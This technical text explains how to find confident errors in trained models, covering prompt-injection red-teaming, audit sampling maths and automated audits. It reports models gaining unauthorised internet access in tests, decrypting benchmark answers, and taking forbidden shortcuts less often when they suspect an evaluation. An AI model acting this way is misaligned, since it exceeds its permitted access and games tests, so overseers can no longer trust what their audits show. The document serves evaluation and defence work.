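Because of the last step, a new strategy earns extra reward only until it has become familiar. The second step, known as dictionary learning, minimises

½‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁

The columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of V are the basic strategies, and A holds the amount of each basic strategy in each description. The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the descriptions. The second term, weighted by α, penalises combinations of many strategies. The attacker's reward still gives success more weight than variety, which should discourage attacks that are new but ineffective.

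To see whether the diversity reward helps, He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without it and divided each run into five phases. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on an unseen family of attacks. They also scored how well a fixed set of earlier strategies explained the attacks, with lower scores meaning more novelty.

| Attacker's reward | How well old strategies explain its attacks, first and last phase | Success of unseen attacks on the defender, first and last phase |
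|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.797, then 0.860 | 20.0%, then 25.0% |
| Success and diversity | 0.777, then 0.659 | 50.0%, then 20.0% |

With the diversity reward, the attacks became more novel and the defenders much better, while the success-only run produced increasingly familiar attacks and slightly worse defenders. But the fall from 50% to 20% exaggerates the benefit, because the diversity run began with a far weaker defender. By the last phase, the two runs' defenders differed by only five points, and the success-only run's first-phase defender was already as good as the diversity run's last. The experiment shows fairly clearly that the reward changes what the attacker looks for, but it is weaker evidence that the defender ends up safer.

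Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest ways to add variety that take fewer resources, such as giving the attacker several sets of instructions or mixing in jailbreaks from outside sources. The outside jailbreaks would help the defender even if the attacker kept using a narrow range of strategies. Each of these methods still depends on strategies that some attacker or person has already found, so none guarantees that the training set covers the kinds of attack a real opponent will use.

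### Training on reasons rather than cases

Some researchers would reply that a model should not need an example of every kind of attack. People who understand why they don't have to follow instructions in a stranger's email can apply that understanding to emails they have never seen. A model that learned the reason for a rule might correct its errors across a whole blind spot, including parts that no search had reached.

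An attacker can rewrite the injected text in endless ways but cannot change what the user asked for. RETA, developed by He and colleagues, therefore trains the model to reason before each action about whether that action follows from the user's request. A judge model checks that this reasoning, which has no prescribed wording, identifies any attempt at redirection and justifies the next step from the request alone.

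An experiment on the same small Qwen3 model separates the effect of reasoning from that of the examples. After the model was trained on attack examples alone, unfamiliar static attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time. Adding reasoning about the user's task to the examples lowered that rate to 4.2%, and lowered the adaptive search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%. The model also regained about five of the 12 points it had lost on ordinary tasks through training. Under attack, it completed 51.2% of users' tasks, compared with 44.5% before any training.

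The gain on static attacks is large, and it came from adding reasons rather than more kinds of attack. He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reasoning about an explicit policy helped models resist new forms of jailbreak. The result for the adaptive search is less certain, because the decline from 40.0% to 27.5% is a drop from 16 successes to 11 in 40 test cases, which could easily be chance. The attacker also still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases, so it found errors that the reasoning did not prevent. An attack may even lead the model to reason its way to a faulty conclusion about what the user wanted.

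GPT-5.6 shows that training on cases can also generalize well if the cases are varied enough. OpenAI's prompt injection training rewarded the defender for ignoring malicious instructions and finishing its task, with no separate reward for giving the right reason. The model still improved against stronger attacks and in an area it had not practised. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same frontier model with the same budget.

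They also work together. The complete version of RETA combines reasoning with varied attacks and reinforcement learning. He and colleagues tested it against six kinds of adaptive attack on two models. Each kind succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages for the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. Because the test covered a limited set of attacks, these results give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and a seventh kind could succeed more often.

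## Auditing a trained model for confident errors

Red-teaming shows that a model can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. To estimate that rate, a team audits the finished model by comparing its answers with the right ones on a sample of inputs. After an uncertainty-directed curriculum, the audit matters most for inputs the model is confident about, because few or no training labels came from them.

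### The steps of an audit

1. Before training, draw a test set at random from the inputs the model will meet in use, and keep the curriculum away from it.
2. After training, run a random audit by checking the model's answers on a random part of this set.
3. Check additional high-confidence answers, especially where a mistake would be expensive.
4. Group the errors by what they have in common.
5. For each group, decide whether to retrain the model or restrict its use.

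The test set has to be drawn before the curriculum runs, because the curriculum changes what is left in the pool. In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 inputs, the curriculum labelled all 1,000 that the model was unsure about. A test set drawn from the remaining 9,000 would include none of these and would give an error rate of 2.2% instead of 2.5%. A filter applied before the curriculum can do more damage, because any kind of input it discards will be missing from both the training data and a test set drawn later.

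A test set also loses its value when its answers leak. Papers and blog posts repeat answers from BrowseComp, a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web, so a model can come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A private test set is safer, as long as nobody uses it to tune the selection rule or to choose between training runs.

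### How many random checks an audit needs

Let p be the share of inputs that lie in a blind spot and get a wrong answer. The probability that n independent random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the team needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

Jethava's proof about pockets of confident errors uses the same formula. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a 95% chance of success, δ is 0.05 and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so n is about 3/p. The same rule applies to starting samples and selection floors.

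| Share of inputs in the blind spot | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance with 50 checks | Chance with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 64% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 600 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.5% | 1% |

The 2% row describes the invented pool, which has 200 confident errors. The curriculum used 1,000 labels without finding any of them, whereas 150 random checks would very probably have found at least one. The formula also means that if n checks find no confident errors, the team can be 95% sure that such errors affect less than about 3/n of inputs, or about 1% for 300 checks.

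As with the selection floor, it helps to find more than one error. If p is the share of checked answers that are wrong, a 95% chance of finding at least three errors takes about 6.3/p checks, or 315 when p is 2%. Estimating a 2% share to within one percentage point takes about 750 checks.

Checking only confident answers raises these chances very little in the invented pool, because nine tenths of the answers are confident. With 100 checks, the chance of finding an error rises from 87% to 89%. The gain is much larger if the team can identify a narrower group in which errors would be serious. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 inputs are confidently answered questions about medicine doses, and ten of the answers are wrong. These errors make up 0.1% of the pool, so the team would need about 3,000 random checks to be likely to find one. They make up 2% of the group, so 150 checks within it are enough.

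Uneven sampling distorts the overall error rate, so the team has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the pool. If confident answers make up 90% of the pool, and an audit finds 5 errors in 250 confident answers and 3 errors in 50 unsure ones, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6%, or 2.4%.

### Why rare and costly errors escape

The number of random checks needed to find an error depends on how often it occurs, regardless of its cost. Suppose one kind of error affects a tenth of all inputs and costs $1 each time, while another affects one input in 100,000 and costs $10,000. Both cost ten cents per input on average. A random audit of 100 inputs is almost certain to find the first kind but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the second. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 checks. A service with ten million requests a day would make the expensive error about 100 times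 a day.

Attenberg and colleagues discuss a real task in which a classifier keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of the pages in each class, only about one page in 20,000 is hate speech labelled as harmless. For each of these, an inspector would find about 1,000 harmless pages labelled as hate speech. Reliable judgements also often require more than one person per page.

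Using the model doesn't necessarily reveal these errors either. A bank eventually learns about an undetected fraud when the customer complains, but an advertiser may never learn that its advertisement appeared next to hate speech.

The usual remedy at the time was to divide the range of confidence into equal bins and inspect the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors than a purely random sample, but most of the extra errors are known unknowns, where the model's confidence was already low.

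### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong. Their system, Beat the Machine, took several attempts to get right.

- In the first version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges checked the pages, which took from minutes to hours, so the workers could not tell whether they were playing well.
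- The next version showed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.
- The researchers then split the task in two. One group of workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed, and the other only for harmless pages that it had flagged.
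- Finally, they made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for an error at nearly 100% confidence and less for an error at 75%.

The researchers compared the final version with inspection by confidence bins. For hate speech, the classifier had misjudged 27% of the pages workers submitted, against 9% of the pages inspectors checked. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence.

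The two percentages aren't based on equal effort, because workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the count leaves out the pages they looked at and dropped. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the method, since most errors from the confidence bins lay near the decision boundary.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the errors formed clusters by training a new classifier on some of the pages the old one had misclassified and testing it on the others. The new classifier did well, which they took as a sign that the errors were systematic. But the old classifier had got every page in this set wrong, so a new one could do well simply by learning to reverse the old one's answers. A more convincing test would mix the errors with correctly classified pages and see whether a classifier could pick out the errors.

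Later projects still relied on people to find errors but guided their search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that approximates the model's confident predictions with readable rules, then asks workers for examples that contradict a rule. For the classifier trained on black dogs and white or brown cats, a rule might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat", and most people could think of a counterexample within seconds. Google Research held a public contest to find confident errors.

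### Searching clusters on a limited budget

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of where to look for confident errors. Their method divides the inputs into groups with common features, then treats the choice between groups as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each query draws a random input from one group and asks a person for the label. The method samples more often from groups that have yielded errors but keeps trying the others. It has to allow for payouts that change over time, since a group can run out of undiscovered errors.

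Suppose the 9,000 confident inputs of the invented pool fall into 20 groups of 450, and all 200 errors are in one group. Querying five inputs per group uses 100 labels and has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Another 50 queries in that group would find about 22 more. Using the same 150 labels on randomly chosen confident inputs would find about three errors. As with other cluster methods, this advantage depends on the errors lying close together.

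A search that only counts errors can spend its whole budget on one cluster of similar errors. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) therefore proposes rewarding coverage, meaning how many inputs the discovered errors represent. Suppose the search has already found an error on a photograph of a white dog. An error on a second white dog might represent only 5 inputs that the first did not, while an error on a dark photograph might represent 40. A coverage-based search would prefer the dark photograph, while a plain count would treat the two as equal.

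This objective is submodular, meaning that each discovery adds less the more the search has already found. Jethava explains that a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step each time, is therefore guaranteed a constant fraction of the best possible result. In the textbook version of the problem, that fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The guarantee applies to coverage as defined by the chosen similarity measure, so its usefulness depends on how good that measure is.

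Neither method needs the training data or changes the classifier, so an outside auditor can use both. Jethava objects that the experiments with both methods used fixed batch sizes, which would not suit varied collections of tens of millions of inputs.

### Audits run by models

Language models can now read far more material than any group of paid workers. The largest recent example came after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such cases.

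| Search | Transcripts covered | Serious incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have had internet access | about 141,000 | 3 |
| All of one team's transcripts, many other evaluations, training environments and more | about 481 million | 4 |

The smaller search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across this set while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it. The mistake resembled that of an uncertainty-directed curriculum, because the team searched where it already expected trouble.

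The larger search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four known ones 24% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of incidents. Auditing a random sample of the 98% of transcripts that the scan did not flag would test the scan.

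Before a release, developers also run automated behavioural audits in which models probe and grade the new model. In a September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5. The overall score alone would not have shown that Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily, and that it ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models.

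A model that grades another model can share its blind spots. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine cheap ratings by a model with expensive ones, usually by people. For each item, their estimate uses

Δ = G + (H − G) · ξ/π

where G is the cheap rating, H is the expensive one, π is the probability of asking for H, and ξ is 1 if the program asked and 0 if it did not. The average of Δ is unbiased as long as π is above zero for every item. The most efficient policy asks people more often about items on which it expects the model's rating to be wrong.

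Suppose a model rating costs one cent and a human rating costs $1. People find fault with 20% of the answers, and the model grader disagrees with them on 4%. If π is the same for all items, the best value is

π = √[(c_G/c_H) · M/(Var(H) − M)] = √[0.01 × 0.04/(0.16 − 0.04)] ≈ 6%

where c_G and c_H are the two costs and M is the mean squared difference between the ratings. The team then needs only about a third of the money that human ratings alone would cost for the same precision.

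The saving disappears if the grader shares the blind spot. Suppose 2% of the answers are wrong and the grader approves all of them. M is then 0.02, slightly more than the 0.0196 variance of the human ratings, so the best policy is to have people rate every item. But the team can estimate M only from human ratings, and a small first batch might well show no disagreement. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge such start-up problems, as well as errors in the grader's own uncertainty estimates.

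### Active testing and wrong labels

Active testing uses a second model, called the surrogate, to decide which test items to label. It picks items in proportion to the loss it expects on them:

a(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) · L(f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the tested model's prediction, L is the loss, and π(y|x) is now the probability the surrogate assigns to label y. Importance weights then remove the bias from the uneven selection.

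Suppose the tested model is 98% sure that a film review is positive. With the usual logarithmic loss, a(x) is about 0.10 if the surrogate is equally sure and 1.97 if the surrogate gives both labels equal probability. Active testing is 20 times as likely to pick the review in the second case. It can therefore find confident errors efficiently, provided the surrogate doesn't make the same errors.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for large models. Their surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and stays fixed afterwards. In tests with Llama-2 models on four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the error of the estimated loss was on average 32% lower than with random selection. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for testing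 a model ten times its size. On harder exam questions, Gemma-3 4B was a particularly efficient surrogate for Llama models, which suggests that using a surrogate from a different model family helps.

The method failed when the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 was both the surrogate and the model being tested on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues checked the sentences with the highest losses and found wrong labels on 75% of the 45 with a loss above 5 and 67% of the 136 with a loss above 3. The method no longer failed after they removed all 136.

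A loss above 5 means that the model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%. An automatic search for confident errors would report exactly these sentences, but in three quarters of them the model was right and the label was wrong. An auditor should therefore have someone recheck the label of every apparent confident error before counting it.

Removing the 136 sentences would be a mistake in such an audit. A third of them had correct labels, so the filter also discarded about 45 cases in which the model was confident and wrong.

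The failure would probably have been similar if all the labels had been right and the model wrong. When the surrogate and the tested model are the same, a(x) is the entropy of the model's own prediction, and active testing becomes uncertainty sampling with weights. It rarely picks a sentence that the model is sure about, and when it picks one with a high loss, the large weight distorts the estimate. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked on the same data.

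Berrada and colleagues also estimate the precision of a single run by resampling the items already picked. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. Resampling cannot account for a cluster the run never reached, so the model may have a blind spot even when the interval is narrow.

### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume the model behaves in the audit as it does in use. An image classifier cannot do otherwise, but a language model may recognise a test and act differently. The UK AI Security Institute examines frontier models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report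 on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic had a model with interpretability tools examine transcripts from its automated audit, and a judge model then scored them. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

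One such estimate comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which put models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment.

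If a model suppresses a share h of its errors when it suspects a test, the number of checks rises from 3/p to

n ≈ 3/[p(1 − h)]

A drop from 34% to 7% corresponds to an h of 79%, so the audit would need about five times as many checks. If the model suppressed every such error, no number of checks would be enough.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the evaluation's correct objective and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. An auditor therefore can't correct for test awareness with a fixed factor.

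The problem is smaller for factual errors. A model that has learned a false claim will probably repeat it even when it detects signs of a test, since those signs don't supply the right answer. For choices such as whether to take a shortcut, the safest sample is a random draw from records of real use, because the model produced them before anyone selected them for an audit.

### Retraining or restricting use

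Once the audit has produced a group of errors, someone has to describe the group in terms that a person or a program can apply to new inputs, such as "white dogs" rather than "inputs 17, 402 and 3,958". People can then use the description to collect more examples or to avoid using the model on them.

Retraining is the better choice when examples are easy to collect and the model can perceive the feature that matters. Attenberg and colleagues warn against just giving the found errors a large weight. A few heavily weighted outliers can ruin the fit in methods such as linear regression, although some methods, such as boosting, gain a lot from extra weight on errors. The team should also keep part of the group out of training. If the model makes no errors on 59 of these fresh examples, the team can be 95% sure that the error rate in the group has fallen below 5%. The examples should include variants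 of the original errors, because the repaired Go programs still lost to slightly different attacks.

Restriction makes more sense when an error would be very harmful, or when the model lacks the information to get the answer right. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Science of Rejection* that learning when to reject a model's predictions should be central to machine learning. A rule that rejects only low-confidence answers accepts every confident error. Suppose the 200 confident errors in the invented pool are all white dogs, and the pool contains 400 pictures of white animals. Sending all 400 to a person, whatever the model's confidence, removes all 200 errors.

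A restriction can take effect immediately, so a team can use it while collecting examples for retraining. People have to handle the rejected cases for as long as the restriction is in place.

### Signs that a curriculum has left a blind spot

The table lists signs an auditor can look for in the training log and audit results, each with a harmless explanation to rule out.

| Sign | Harmless explanation |
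|---|---|
| The random audit finds many more errors than the model's confidence implies, such as 6 in 100 answers at 99% | The audit labels are wrong |
| Errors on unsure inputs fall from round to round, but the number of confident errors stays the same | There are too few confident errors in the audit to show a trend |
| The confident errors share a feature that almost no selected training example has | The feature is just as rare in use, and the errors cost little |
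| Few unsure inputs remain in the pool, but the error rate on the untouched test set has stopped falling | The remaining errors come from noise that no label would remove |
| A model from another developer confidently gives different answers to one kind of input | The other model is wrong |

None of these signs proves that the curriculum caused the blind spot, because a model trained on randomly chosen examples can have the same one. The team can again compare the model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen labeled examples, this time testing both on the affected group. If the randomly trained model gets the group right, the team should raise the selection floor or add labels from that group. If both models fail, the cause is more likely to be a missing feature, systematically wrong labels or too few examples, and a different selection rule may not help.
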